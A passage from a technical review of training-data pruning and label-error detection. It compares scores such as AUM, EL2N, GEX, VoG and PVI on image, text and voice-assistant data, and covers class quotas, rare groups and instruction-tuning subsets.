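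AUM almost completely failed when 40% of the labels were wrong in the same way. If 40% of birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to give a typical bird probabilities of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog". A mislabelled bird then has a margin of about −0.4. A bird assigned to the non-existent class has a margin of about −1.8, because that class contains only one image in eleven. This makes the cutoff too low to catch most of the mislabelled birds. Pleiss and colleagues consider such systematic noise uncommon, and AUM still worked well at 20%.

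The gains were smaller on real data. On WebVision50, a set of images labelled with the search terms used to find them, AUM removed 18% of the images and lowered the error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On ImageNet, which people had labelled carefully, it removed under 3% and the error hardly changed.

### Self-influence and memorised errors

Kim and colleagues compared how well several scores detect label errors. The table gives each score's AUROC for ranking errors above correct examples. The random errors affect 10% of the labels, and the human errors are annotators' real mistakes. DBpedia contains short encyclopedia texts sorted by topic, and the text classifier was a simple model that averages word embeddings. The TracIn scores use compressed gradients from five checkpoints.

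| Score | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-100, human | DBpedia, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 73.3 | 59.2 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 45.2 |
| TracIn self-influence | 89.6 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 69.0 | 98.4 |
| EL2N | 98.3 | 96.4 | 93.6 | 84.7 | 99.6 |
| GEX | 99.7 | 99.3 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 99.8 |

EL2N did well partly because Kim and colleagues computed it after 20 of 200 epochs, before the network had memorised most of the mislabelled examples. Forgetting did badly because it was computed without Toneva and colleagues' correction for examples the network never learns, so mislabelled examples of this kind counted as never forgotten. On ImageNet its AUROC was below 2%, meaning it almost always ranked mislabelled examples below correctly labelled ones.

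AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when errors are rare. Average precision is roughly the share of real errors among flagged examples, averaged over different cutoffs. On CIFAR-100 with random errors, where guessing would give an average precision of 10%, TracIn reached only 22%, compared with 74% for EL2N and 96% for GEX.

Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness of self-influence to squaring the gradient. They found that gradients in a trained network roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, and proved that squaring such gradients gives a distribution of scores with a single peak. Correctly labelled and mislabelled examples therefore don't form two separate peaks, as they can with exact retraining. The single peak makes it hard to choose a cutoff, but the ranking can still be good if the mislabelled examples are all in the upper tail.

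Memorisation may matter more. When Kim and colleagues used gradients from only the final checkpoint, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.6% to 62.7%. By then the network fits mislabelled examples almost as well as correctly labelled ones, so the gradients of both are small.

GEX, their geometric-ensemble method, makes use of the fact that memorised errors are fragile. It starts from the trained model, fine-tunes it briefly to produce 32 slightly different copies, and measures how each example's loss changes:

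GEX self-influence = the average over copies of (loss in the copy − loss in the trained model)².

The loss on a typical picture might go from 0.01 to 0.03, giving a score of 0.0004, while the loss on a mislabelled picture that the model has memorised might jump from 0.01 to 1.5, giving a score of 2.2. When Kim and colleagues replaced the real change in loss with an estimate based on the gradient, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 64.1%. GEX needs only the final checkpoint, so it also works on a published model if the training data are available.

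### The loss of a pretrained language model

A simpler way to avoid memorisation is to rank examples the model has not trained on. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained model on one part of a dataset and sorted the held-out examples by loss.

They also made the errors more realistic. In part of SNLI, five annotators labelled each sentence pair, so they replaced some final labels with the label of an annotator who disagreed, until 5% were wrong. They tested several kinds of noise on TweetNLP, a set of tweets in which each word is labelled with its part of speech. Random errors had unusually high losses and were easy to spot. The losses of human errors, and of real errors in IMDB film reviews, overlapped much more with those of correct labels.

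Human errors also do more damage than random ones. When Chong and colleagues added random errors to the TweetNLP training labels, accuracy on correct test labels stayed high. With the most realistic human errors, that accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy on equally noisy test labels appeared to rise. An engineer who had only the noisy test labels would have thought the model was improving.

On SNLI, checking the 5% of pairs with the highest loss found 45% of the errors, and checking 10% found 66%. With a small network that used pretrained word vectors but no pretrained language model, the same checks found 22% and 34%. The 45% result corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.29 on the overlap that Anand and colleagues measured, against a chance level of 0.03. Errors in SNLI are therefore detectable even when they are realistic. Chong and colleagues used a stronger model than Anand and colleagues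 and ranked pairs it had not seen, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

Pretraining helped much less with systematic errors. In one version of TweetNLP, about 20% of the labels were wrong, meaning that a majority of crowd workers disagreed with experts. Checking about 20% of the words found 47% of the errors with the pretrained model and 44% with the small network. A model trained on consistently wrong labels learns to make the same mistakes, so its loss is low even on new examples with those errors.

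On real data, crowd workers confirmed label errors in 68% of the IMDB reviews and 64% of the Amazon reviews that the pretrained model flagged. In one IMDB review labelled "positive", the reviewer called the film's content "pretty horrible".

### Benchmarks with realistic errors

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many ways of turning a model's outputs during training into an error score. Each method flagged as many examples as there were errors, and the table shows the percentage of errors each missed. The third row simulates annotators' confusion by swapping each class with only one other. The score in the last column is the margin computed from probabilities averaged over epochs.

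| Dataset and errors | Share wrong | Random choice | Final loss | Average confidence | AUM | Margin of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 80 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 20% | 80 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, one other class | 20% | 80 | 49.3 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, human | 9% | 91 | 33.9 | 25.2 | 23.9 | 23.4 |
| Clothing1M, real | 38% | 62 | 32.3 | 31.6 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
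| Food-101N, real | 19% | 81 | 43.8 | 33.1 | 37.7 | 35.1 |

Averaging over epochs nearly always beat using the final loss. The margin helped most when each class was confused with only one other, as the example of the two dog pictures suggests. Every method in the table missed at least 23% of the human or real errors, whereas the lowest miss rate for random errors in CIFAR-10 was about 7%. Part of that gap comes from the lower share of errors in the human-labelled version. But even with 40% human errors, the margin of averages missed 12.6% of them, about twice the 5.7% it missed with 50% random errors.

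Pickler and colleagues also tested whether it is better to score examples the model has not seen, by splitting the training set into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others. This made AUM worse at detecting errors on every CIFAR dataset. On CIFAR-10 with 9% human errors, it reduced the share of errors missed from 33.4% to 29.9% when the margin was taken only from the final epoch, by which time memorisation may have hidden more of them. Averaging the margin over training, as AUM does, may therefore make the extra models unnecessary.

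This benchmark did not include text or VoG. An engineer who has saved checkpoints for VoG can use them to calculate margins instead, which takes less compute because margins require no gradients. The evidence that margins find labelling errors is also much stronger than the evidence that VoG does.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) covers 19 text and tabular datasets. Its wrong labels come from simple rules that an automated system might use to label data. The errors cluster where the rules disagree or do not apply, which makes them more realistic than random flips. Calibrating the model, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right, improved detection.

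False alarms remain even when the errors are real. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) ranked handwriting samples by how badly a model's transcription matched the label, and people checked the top of the ranking. They found label or content errors in five of six datasets. In the three with enough flagged samples to measure precision, the false alarms among the top 50 were correctly labelled samples that were hard to read.

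## Rare classes and the effect of normalisation

Removing part of a dataset can change its mix of classes as well as its size. This risk is hard to see in SNLI because its three labels are almost equally common. In commercial data, one class may have thousands of times as many examples as another, and the choice between class and dataset normalisation then affects how many examples of the rare class remain.

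### Eight requests ranked twice

Suppose a voice assistant's training set contains six music requests with raw VoG scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4, and two health requests with scores of 5 and 7. The music scores have a mean of 2 and the health scores have a mean of 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. All eight scores together have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Request | Raw VoG | Class-normalised | Dataset-normalised |
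|---|---|---|---|
| Music 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Music 3, 4 and 5 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Music 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Health 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Health 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The two health requests rank as the hardest under dataset normalisation, but under class normalisation a music request ranks hardest and the first health request ties for easiest. An engineer who removes the three easiest requests therefore loses one of the two health requests under class normalisation and neither under dataset normalisation.

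Dataset normalisation subtracts one number from every score and divides by another, so it leaves the order of the raw scores unchanged. Class normalisation compares each request only with others of its class. If the scores have a similar distribution in every class, pruning by class-normalised scores removes about the same share of each class.

Class normalisation also limits how high a rare example can rank, because in a class of *n* examples no score can lie more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations from the class mean. If a class contains only two health requests and their raw scores differ, their normalised scores are always −1 and 1. In a class of ten, no example can score above 3. The limit is too high to matter in practice for large classes, so their most extreme examples fill the top of the ranking.

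### Unlabelled pairs at both ends

Some scores in the SNLI rankings that Anand and colleagues published exceed the same limit. Pairs without an agreed label fill the hardest end under class normalisation and the easiest end under dataset normalisation. Those at the hardest end score 10,000, which can't be a real class-normalised score. SNLI's training data contains 785 unlabelled pairs, according to a count by Potts, so the highest possible score in that group is 28. Even a group containing all 550,152 training pairs could not produce a score above about 742. Anand and colleagues cut off high scores at 10,000, according to the caption, so the computed values may have been larger still.

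This supports the inference that the software treated the unlabelled pairs as a separate class and divided by a standard deviation of almost zero. The ten pairs listed under dataset normalisation also support it, since they all have exactly the same score, −0.714. The same could happen to a genuine rare class of a few near-identical texts. Setting a minimum standard deviation would prevent this.

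Class normalisation gave slightly better accuracy on SNLI than dataset normalisation, but the experiment also changed the sampling method, which might explain the difference. For class-normalised scores, Anand and colleagues removed every pair below a cut-off. For dataset-normalised scores, a cut-off removed too many entailment pairs, so they drew pairs at random instead, with probabilities that rose exponentially with the score. Unlabelled pairs can't explain the difference in accuracy, because they make up only 0.14% of SNLI.

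### A Japanese voice assistant

Anand and colleagues then compared the two schemes on Japanese requests to a commercial voice assistant. A domain classifier first assigns each request to a domain, such as Music or Shopping. A model specific to that domain then works out what the user wants and picks out names, such as an artist's. All are compressed Japanese BERT models. The researchers computed VoG only for the domain classifier, but used the pruned data to fine-tune the models at both stages.

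They again drew examples at random, but this time with probabilities that rose linearly with the score, because they worried that exponential weights would discard too many easy requests and keep too many noisy ones. For example, if the lowest score in the dataset is −0.7, a request with a score of 10 is about 50 times as likely to be drawn first as one with a score of −0.5. With exponential weights, it would be about 36,000 times as likely.

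To get these probabilities, they shifted and stretched the scores to run from just above 0 to 1. This step makes raw and dataset-normalised VoG scores identical, so "dataset-normalised" sampling here is the same as sampling by raw VoG.

The historical data contained 10.9 million requests, and the test data contained about 3 million. Stratified sampling selects requests at random while keeping each domain's share fixed. The table shows the rise in errors relative to a model trained on all the data, averaged over three samples. In the last column, a request counts as an error if the system got any part of it wrong.

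| Sampling method | Data removed | Rise in domain errors | Rise in errors of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Stratified | 52% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Class-normalised VoG | 52% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Dataset-normalised VoG | 52% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Class-normalised VoG | 46% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Dataset-normalised VoG | 46% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Dataset-normalised VoG | 14% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

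Pruning with dataset-normalised VoG raised the error rate by 3% relative to the full model, half the 6% increase from random pruning. Anand and colleagues do not publish the underlying error rates, but if the full model put 10% of requests in the wrong domain, the rate would rise to 10.3% with dataset-normalised VoG and 10.6% with random pruning.

Random and stratified sampling should give nearly the same result here, because a random half of 10.9 million requests has almost the same mix of domains as the full set, except for the very smallest domains. The 0.8-point gap between them is probably mostly noise. Class-normalised VoG falls between the two, so it was no better than random selection for domain errors. Dataset-normalised VoG leads by about three times the gap between random and stratified sampling.

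The lead of dataset-normalised VoG probably came mostly from its new mix of domains. Class-normalised VoG and stratified sampling keep a similar mix and differ mainly in which requests they choose within each domain, and choosing by VoG brought no gain in domain accuracy. Dataset-normalised VoG ranks the requests within a domain in the same order as class-normalised VoG but changes how many come from each domain, and domain errors rose by much less. The study did not test this explanation with a random sample that had the same mix of domains as dataset-normalised VoG.

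### What happened to the small domains

The next table shows the mix for seven domains. Changes in domain error are relative to the model trained on all the data. Class normalisation changed no domain's share by more than 7%.

| Domain | Share of all training data | Mean dataset-normalised VoG | Change in share, dataset-normalised | Change in errors, dataset-normalised | Change in errors, class-normalised |
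|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 18% | 0.10 | about 0 | −4% | −3% |
| Home Automation | 12% | −0.24 | −29% | −6% | −16% |
| Knowledge | 11% | 0.11 | +27% | +12% | +16% |
| Notifications | 7% | −0.29 | −37% | −2% | +22% |
| Video | 6% | 0.86 | +43% | −1% | +9% |
| Shopping | 5% | 0.15 | +18% | −11% | −3% |
| Health & Fitness | under 1% | 1.52 | +84% | +4% | +29% |

Health & Fitness had the highest average VoG, and its share of the data grew the most, by 84%. Since 52% of the data was removed overall, this means Health & Fitness kept about 88% of its requests, while Notifications kept about 30%. Domain errors for health requests rose by 4% with dataset normalisation and 29% with class normalisation.

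The health figures are probably based on few requests. Only 4% of the health domain's training data came from real users and the rest was synthetic, which implies fewer than about 5,400 real requests. A domain that small can't account for much of the overall improvement. Anand and colleagues name Video as a main contributor.

A domain's share doesn't fully determine its errors. Notifications lost more than a third of its share under dataset normalisation and only 7% under class normalisation, yet it did better under dataset normalisation. A request can go to the wrong domain because of the examples that other domains keep, so each domain's result depends on the whole mix. Home Automation went against the general pattern and did better with class normalisation.

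Video also shows how class-normalised scores can mislead comparisons between domains. Class normalisation gives every domain a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it removes any difference in average difficulty and leaves only differences in the shape of the distribution. In Video, 37% of requests had class-normalised scores below −0.5, against 2% in Music, and Anand and colleagues suggest that this may point to redundant Video data. But by raw VoG, Video was the second-hardest of the seven domains. Sampling that increased Video's share by 43% kept its error rate about level, while class-normalised sampling, which left its share almost unchanged, raised its errors by 9%.

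### Eleven days with real users

Anand and colleagues also ran a randomised study with users of the assistant. For 11 days, half of the users had a system trained on all the historical data and half had one trained on about 50% of it. Both systems were also trained on synthetic data, so the second had about 40% less training data in total.

| Measure | Relative change with pruning | 95% confidence interval |
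|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable errors | −1.18% | −2.00% to −0.35% |
| Predicted defects, all requests | +0.45% | −0.18% to +1.09% |
| Predicted defects, less common requests | +0.56% | +0.003% to +1.09% |

An unrecoverable error is a request that the system can't act on. A separate model predicts defects from the system's response and signals such as user interruptions. "Less common requests" means the least frequent 40% of traffic.

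The fall in unrecoverable errors doesn't necessarily mean that more users got what they wanted. It came largely from Video, where such errors fell by 11.6%. Anand and colleagues found that the new system was sending some requests to Music or Knowledge that had previously gone to Video. Predicted defects in Music rose by 2.6%. Playing the wrong album counts as a defect but not as an unrecoverable error, because the system has acted on the request. They did not test the changes in individual domains for statistical significance.

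The overall figures probably understate the harm pruning did to the statistical models, because the assistant handles its most frequent requests, such as "stop", with fixed rules that don't depend on the training data. Performance on less common requests, which rely more on the trained models, got slightly worse.

The study had no group of users with a system trained on randomly pruned data. It is therefore good evidence that the training data was redundant, but it gives little evidence about whether VoG chose better requests than random selection would have.

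It also did not test VoG alone. Pruning by the domain classifier's scores had made the system worse at recognising names, so the researchers averaged the VoG-based sampling score with one based on entropy. For each type of request, they recorded the patterns of words and labels in the training data, including the names themselves. A request for music by Howard Shore thus has a different pattern from a request for music by someone else. If *P*(*t*) is the share of requests with pattern *t*, then

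entropy = −(the sum over *t* of *P*(*t*) × log₂ *P*(*t*)).

A request type with four equally common patterns has an entropy of 2 bits. Every request of the same type gets the same entropy score, and more varied types are more likely to be selected.

This measure puts rare classes at a disadvantage, because the entropy of *n* recorded requests can't exceed log₂ *n*. A type with 16 requests is limited to 4 bits, however varied its users' speech is. Health & Fitness had the highest VoG of the seven domains but the lowest entropy (6.1 bits, against 14.8 for Music), so averaging the two scores must have removed part of the protection that VoG gave it.

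Synthetic data also protected the small domains. Some had fewer than 20 historical requests, and Anand and colleagues considered the resulting errors unacceptable for real users, so they added synthetic examples before the study. The user results therefore can't show what would happen to a rare class with only its own pruned data.

### Sexism detection

*Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* tested VoG, EL2N and PVI on a task where the rare class is the one that matters. The training set had 4,676 sexist texts (about 20%) and 18,865 others. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, averaged each score over three runs, and removed 5% to 60% of the texts, choosing the easiest, the hardest or a random sample. They measured performance by macro-F1, which gives the two classes equal weight, so a model that misses most of the sexist texts can't score well.

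Removing up to half the texts at random made little difference. Removing the texts rated easiest by VoG was no better than random removal up to 30%, and clearly worse beyond that. On SNLI, VoG had done best at high pruning rates.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the sexism study used class-normalised VoG, and that version also did no better than random selection at preventing domain errors on the voice assistant. Nobody tested dataset-normalised VoG on the sexism data.

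There is also some doubt about which score the researchers used. The highest and lowest VoG scores they list are about 0.048 and −0.005, which is too narrow a range for scores with a standard deviation of 1. The figures would make sense if the software subtracted the class mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

The learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ may matter too. It was one-fiftieth of the rate Anand and colleagues used for their SNLI encoder, so some of the ten checkpoints may still have come from the early stage of training. With images, VoG from that stage gave high scores to easy examples.

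PVI and EL2N failed more severely. Removing the easiest 20% by PVI eliminated almost all the sexist texts. Removing more than 25% from the hard end by EL2N did the same, so the two scores disagreed about whether these texts were easy or hard.

PVI's result is probably due to its formula, which allows rare labels a higher maximum score. Without the text, a model that has learned the label frequencies gives "sexist" a probability of about 0.20 and "not sexist" about 0.80. The highest possible PVI is therefore −log₂ 0.20, or about 2.3 bits, for a sexist text and −log₂ 0.80, or about 0.3 bits, for one that is not sexist. The five highest scores in the study, all about 2.35 bits, belong to sexist texts.

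With these frequencies, a sexist text ranks as easier than every non-sexist one once the model gives "sexist" a probability above roughly 25%, even though the model may still classify that text wrongly. Since sexist texts made up 20% of the data, removing the "easiest" 20% removed nearly all of them.

Class normalisation would solve this problem, because the probability without the text is the same for every text in a class and subtracting the class mean removes it. PVI would then rank each text only against others with the same label. Class normalisation is therefore the safer choice for PVI, even though it appeared to hurt VoG on the voice assistant.

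Whether pruning by EL2N protects rare classes depends on whether the engineer removes easy or hard examples. Models usually fit rare classes less well, so their examples score as hard and are more likely to be lost when the hardest examples are removed. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same with images in *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection*. They took a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class was smaller than the one before, and removed the 20% of images with the highest EL2N. The largest class kept 91% of its images and the smallest kept 58%. Engineers often remove the hardest examples because they suspect label errors, so they can shrink the rare classes without noticing.

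### Setting a quota for each class

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found in *DRoP* that common pruning scores rarely improved the accuracy of the worst class and could make it much worse. One of these scores, Dynamic Uncertainty, averages how much the probability of the correct label varies over short stretches of training. It gave some of the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, but removed entire classes when only 10% of the images were kept. An engineer can avoid this by deciding how many examples to keep from each class before choosing which ones.

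They show with a simple model that equal class sizes aren't always best. Suppose a classifier must separate two equally common classes using a single number. Class A has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and class B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of A and 12.1% of B. Moving it towards A's mean makes both error rates 9.1%, which lowers the worst class's error by 3 percentage points and raises the average error by less than 1.

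A model trained to minimise its average error will learn the second cut-off if B has twice as many training examples as A. More generally, the number of examples in each class should be proportional to that class's standard deviation. To halve the dataset, the engineer would keep a random third of A and a random two thirds of B.

The random choice is essential. If the engineer instead removes the examples nearest each class mean, A loses more examples than B, as intended, but the cut-off hardly moves because the examples near it remain in their old proportions.

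Real data don't come with a known spread for each class, so Vysogorets and colleagues use each class's error rate on held-out data instead:

share of class *k* to keep = overall share to keep × (error rate of class *k* / average error rate).

The average weights each class by its size. If two equally large classes have error rates of 10% and 30%, and half the data is to be kept, the method keeps 25% of the first class and 75% of the second. If a class's quota exceeds 100%, the method keeps the whole class and divides the surplus among the others. It then selects examples at random within each class.

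Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised the worst class's accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points. Keeping all the data and giving difficult classes more weight in training raised the worst class's accuracy by only 5.7 points. On deliberately unbalanced versions of Tiny ImageNet, the method beat EL2N on both average and worst-class accuracy.

Another experiment used forgetting and GraNd scores only to set the number of images per class, and the images were then chosen at random. This often gave higher worst-class accuracy than also using the scores to choose the images. The voice-assistant results fit that pattern, since VoG seemed to help by changing the mix of domains rather than by picking better requests within each domain.

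Zhang and colleagues likewise found that selecting the same share of images from every class can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ranking all images together by EL2N gave better results. Their method keeps a larger share of the images in classes with higher average EL2N, and selects images from a suitable range of difficulty within each class. On a dataset of 10,000 plant and animal species, with 80% of the images removed, it reached 46.5% accuracy, compared with 36.8% for random selection and 54.3% for the full dataset.

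But a class quota does not fix a bad choice of examples within each class. Liu and Han kept equal numbers per class when they selected the hardest 5% of CIFAR-10 by EL2N, and accuracy still collapsed. The same happened on a set of retinal scans with four classes. Training on a random 5% of the scans came within a percentage point of the full dataset's nearly perfect accuracy, while training on the 5% selected by EL2N gave 27.7%, barely better than guessing.

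Quotas also depend on reliable error rates, which are hardest to get for rare classes. If a class has 20 held-out examples and a true error rate of 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the class could easily get half or one and a half times its proper quota by chance. The published tests of quotas used images, so any benefit for text classifiers is still an extrapolation from those results.

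### Rare groups inside a class

Balancing the classes doesn't protect a rare group within one of them. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied datasets where a misleading feature usually appears with one class. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, so a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The rare groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

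Two of the ten datasets contain text. In CivilComments, where the model classifies comments as toxic or neutral, mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are more common in toxic comments. In MultiNLI, words such as "no" and "never" are more common in contradictions. Dharmasiri and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on both, after balancing the sizes of the selected classes as far as the data allowed. The table gives accuracy on the worst group when the examples were chosen at random or were the hardest by EL2N score.

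| Dataset | Random, 40% kept | Hardest, 40% kept | Random, 60% kept | Hardest, 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 67.3 | 73.2 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 72.4 | 55.4 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 65.3 |

Keeping the hardest images helped on Waterbirds, probably because images with the wrong background are hard, so more of them are kept. On CivilComments, keeping the hardest examples clearly hurt results at both sizes. The MultiNLI results conflict and may be mostly noise. Random selection on CivilComments did 5 points better with 40% of the data than with 60%, so differences of that size are weak evidence.

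Average accuracy can hide a large loss on the worst group. Training on the hardest 60% of CivilComments gave an average accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 90.1% for a random selection, but accuracy on the worst group was 17 points lower.

EL2N selected more comments that contradict the misleading pattern than random selection would, and the hard subsets were less biased than random ones by the researchers' measure. To see why this might not help, the researchers returned to images and fixed the number of examples from each group. In very small subsets of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was lower when they chose the hardest examples within each group than when they chose at random.

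## Fine-tuning and pretraining generative language models

A generative model has a correct logit for every token of an answer, while a classifier has only one per example. To give a training example a single score, researchers have to average or multiply the values for its tokens, and this choice affects which examples look difficult.

### One score for many tokens

Pandia and colleagues adapted VoG and four other difficulty scores to fine-tuning data that pairs a question with an answer. For VoG, they take the gradient of each answer token's logit with respect to the embeddings of the question, then average over the answer. If the answer has *M* tokens, the result for the question's *k*th token at one checkpoint is

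*G*(*k*) = (1/*M*) × the sum over answer tokens *j* of the gradient of logit *j* with respect to embedding *k*.

The remaining steps are the same as for a classifier:

raw VoG = the average, over all the numbers in *G*, of their variance across checkpoints

extended VoG = (raw VoG − dataset mean) / dataset standard deviation.

The printed formula leaves out the sum over checkpoints, as the one by Anand and colleagues did, presumably by mistake.

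Averaging the gradients over the answer's tokens before taking the variance across checkpoints saves compute, because the average gradient is the gradient of the average logit, which takes one backward pass regardless of the answer's length. But it can also hide instability. Suppose an answer has two tokens. Across three checkpoints, the gradient with respect to one input value in the question is 0, 1 and 2 for the first token and 2, 1 and 0 for the second. Both gradients change, but their average is always 1, so this input value adds nothing to VoG.

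Confidence uses the probabilities *p*(1) to *p*(*n*) that the model gives to the *n* answer tokens:

confidence = the average over epochs of the *n*th root of *p*(1) × *p*(2) × … × *p*(*n*).

Variability is the standard deviation across epochs of the same root, which is the nth root of the joint probability of an answer's n tokens. Without the root, long answers would always look hard, since 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003. Perplexity, the most common difficulty score for generative models, is 1 divided by this root for a single model. A single unlikely token can dominate it. Four tokens at 0.9 give a perplexity of 1.1, but changing one of them to 0.01 lowers the root to 0.29 and raises the perplexity to 3.4.

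PVI uses the probability of the whole answer without normalising for length, so it sums bits over the tokens. If the question adds 0.1 bits per token, a 10-token answer has a PVI of 1 bit and a 100-token answer has a PVI of 10 bits. Treating the examples with the lowest PVI as the hardest may therefore favour short answers.

### Five scores on question answering

Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B from Meta and OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. They used three multiple-choice datasets: Social IQa, about social situations; CommonsenseQA, about general knowledge; and CosmosQA, about short everyday stories. They chose datasets where fine-tuning made a large difference. On CosmosQA, for example, it raised Llama 3's accuracy from 60.6% to 85.3%. They then kept the 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of training examples that each score ranked hardest, and compared the results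 with those from random selection.

VoG had the highest average accuracy of the five difficulty scores. It did best on CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA for both models, while variability did best on Social IQa. But random selection often matched or beat the best difficulty score. With half the data, most methods, including random selection, came close to the accuracy of the full dataset, which left little room for improvement.

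These tasks are a weak test of generation. An answer counted as correct if its first token matched the label of the right option, so the model only had to choose among a few labels. The researchers also kept only the hardest examples, a strategy that had already failed on heavily pruned image datasets, and did not test examples from the middle of the ranking. The results are good evidence against training on the hardest examples alone, but they don't rule out other uses of the scores.

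### Measuring coverage

Pandia and colleagues suspected that the hardest examples came from too few regions of the data, as Zheng and colleagues had found with images. To measure this, they represented each training example by the hidden state of the model before fine-tuning, a list of numbers from its last layer, and grouped similar examples into clusters. They then compared the share of the full dataset in each cluster, *P*, with the share of the selected subset, *Q*, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

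divergence = ½ × KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ × KL(*Q*, *M*),

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P*, *M*) is the sum over clusters of *P* × log(*P*/*M*). The divergence is zero if the shares match. For a dataset with two equally large clusters, a subset split 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.007 bits and one split 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.15. Because the result depends on the number of clusters, the researchers averaged it over many clusterings.

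Random selection had the lowest divergence for both models, on all three datasets and at every subset size. Across methods and sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that represented the data better usually gave higher accuracy.

Subset size probably accounts for part of that correlation. A subset with 75% of the data has to resemble the full dataset more closely than a badly chosen 1% does, and it gives the model more to learn from, so divergence would fall and accuracy would rise with size even if coverage had no effect. Calculating the correlation separately for each size would remove this problem. Pandia and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether coverage causes the difference.

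They also tried selecting for coverage directly. Their method groups the data into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then picks one example at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, it did about as well as random selection, though its accuracy rose more steadily as the subset grew. Choosing the example with the highest perplexity in each cluster didn't improve results, and made them worse with small subsets. D2 Pruning, an existing method that balances difficulty and diversity, also did badly with small subsets of CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA.

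Picking one example from each cluster does not minimise the divergence, because it gives a cluster of 5 examples the same weight as a cluster of 500. Sparse regions therefore get a larger share than they would in a random sample. That makes little difference when the data all concern one task, but it could matter a great deal in a mixture of tasks.

### A mixture of many tasks

Tülu 3 is such a mixture, covering many subjects and kinds of task. It is used for instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model to follow users' requests. Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on parts of a 50,000-example sample of it and tested the model on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, BBH has difficult reasoning problems, and HumanEval has 164 Python programming tasks, each counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts works.

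| Method | MMLU, 5% kept | MMLU, 25% kept | BBH, 5% kept | BBH, 25% kept | HumanEval, 5% kept | HumanEval, 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoG | 59.6 | 61.2 | 46.8 | 48.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 |
| Variability | 61.8 | 61.9 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| Confidence | 61.6 | 62.1 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Perplexity | 61.0 | 61.7 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Random | 61.2 | 61.7 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
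| Coverage | 62.6 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 31.8 | 40.2 |
| All data | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

With 25% of the data, coverage scored highest on all three benchmarks. On HumanEval, it beat random selection by 2.7 points, or about four programming tasks, while VoG scored 5.2 points below random selection. No method came within 5 points of the full dataset on HumanEval, so the discarded examples were still useful for programming.

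The ranking of methods is less clear on other benchmarks. On HumanEval with 5% of the data kept, random selection beat coverage by 4.7 points, and VoG also beat coverage. Random selection's score then fell to 31.1 when the share kept doubled to 10%, which suggests that differences of about 5 points can be noise. On BBH with 25% kept, all six methods were within half a point of each other. Coverage's most consistent advantage was on MMLU, where it led at every size from 5% up and VoG came last.

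When only 1% of the training data was kept, selecting it by some difficulty scores gave very poor results. The BBH score was 7.5 with variability and 11.5 with perplexity, compared with 45.7 with VoG and 47.4 with random selection. The 1% subset had 500 examples, which at the researchers' batch size give only about 12 updates over three epochs. That is hardly enough to destroy a model's ability to reason, so the model may instead have learned to answer in a form that the benchmark's exact matching rejects.

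### Difficulty scores in pretraining

Pretraining data has no separate questions and answers. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, split web text into passages of 2,048 tokens and scored each in three ways:

- Perplexity came from an existing language model.
- EL2N was the length of the error vector, averaged over the tokens.
- For memorisation, they prompted a model with 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced exactly.

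They kept 10% to 70% of the text from the bottom, middle or top of each ranking, and trained a model with 124 million parameters on each subset. Every run used the same number of training steps, so smaller subsets were repeated more often.

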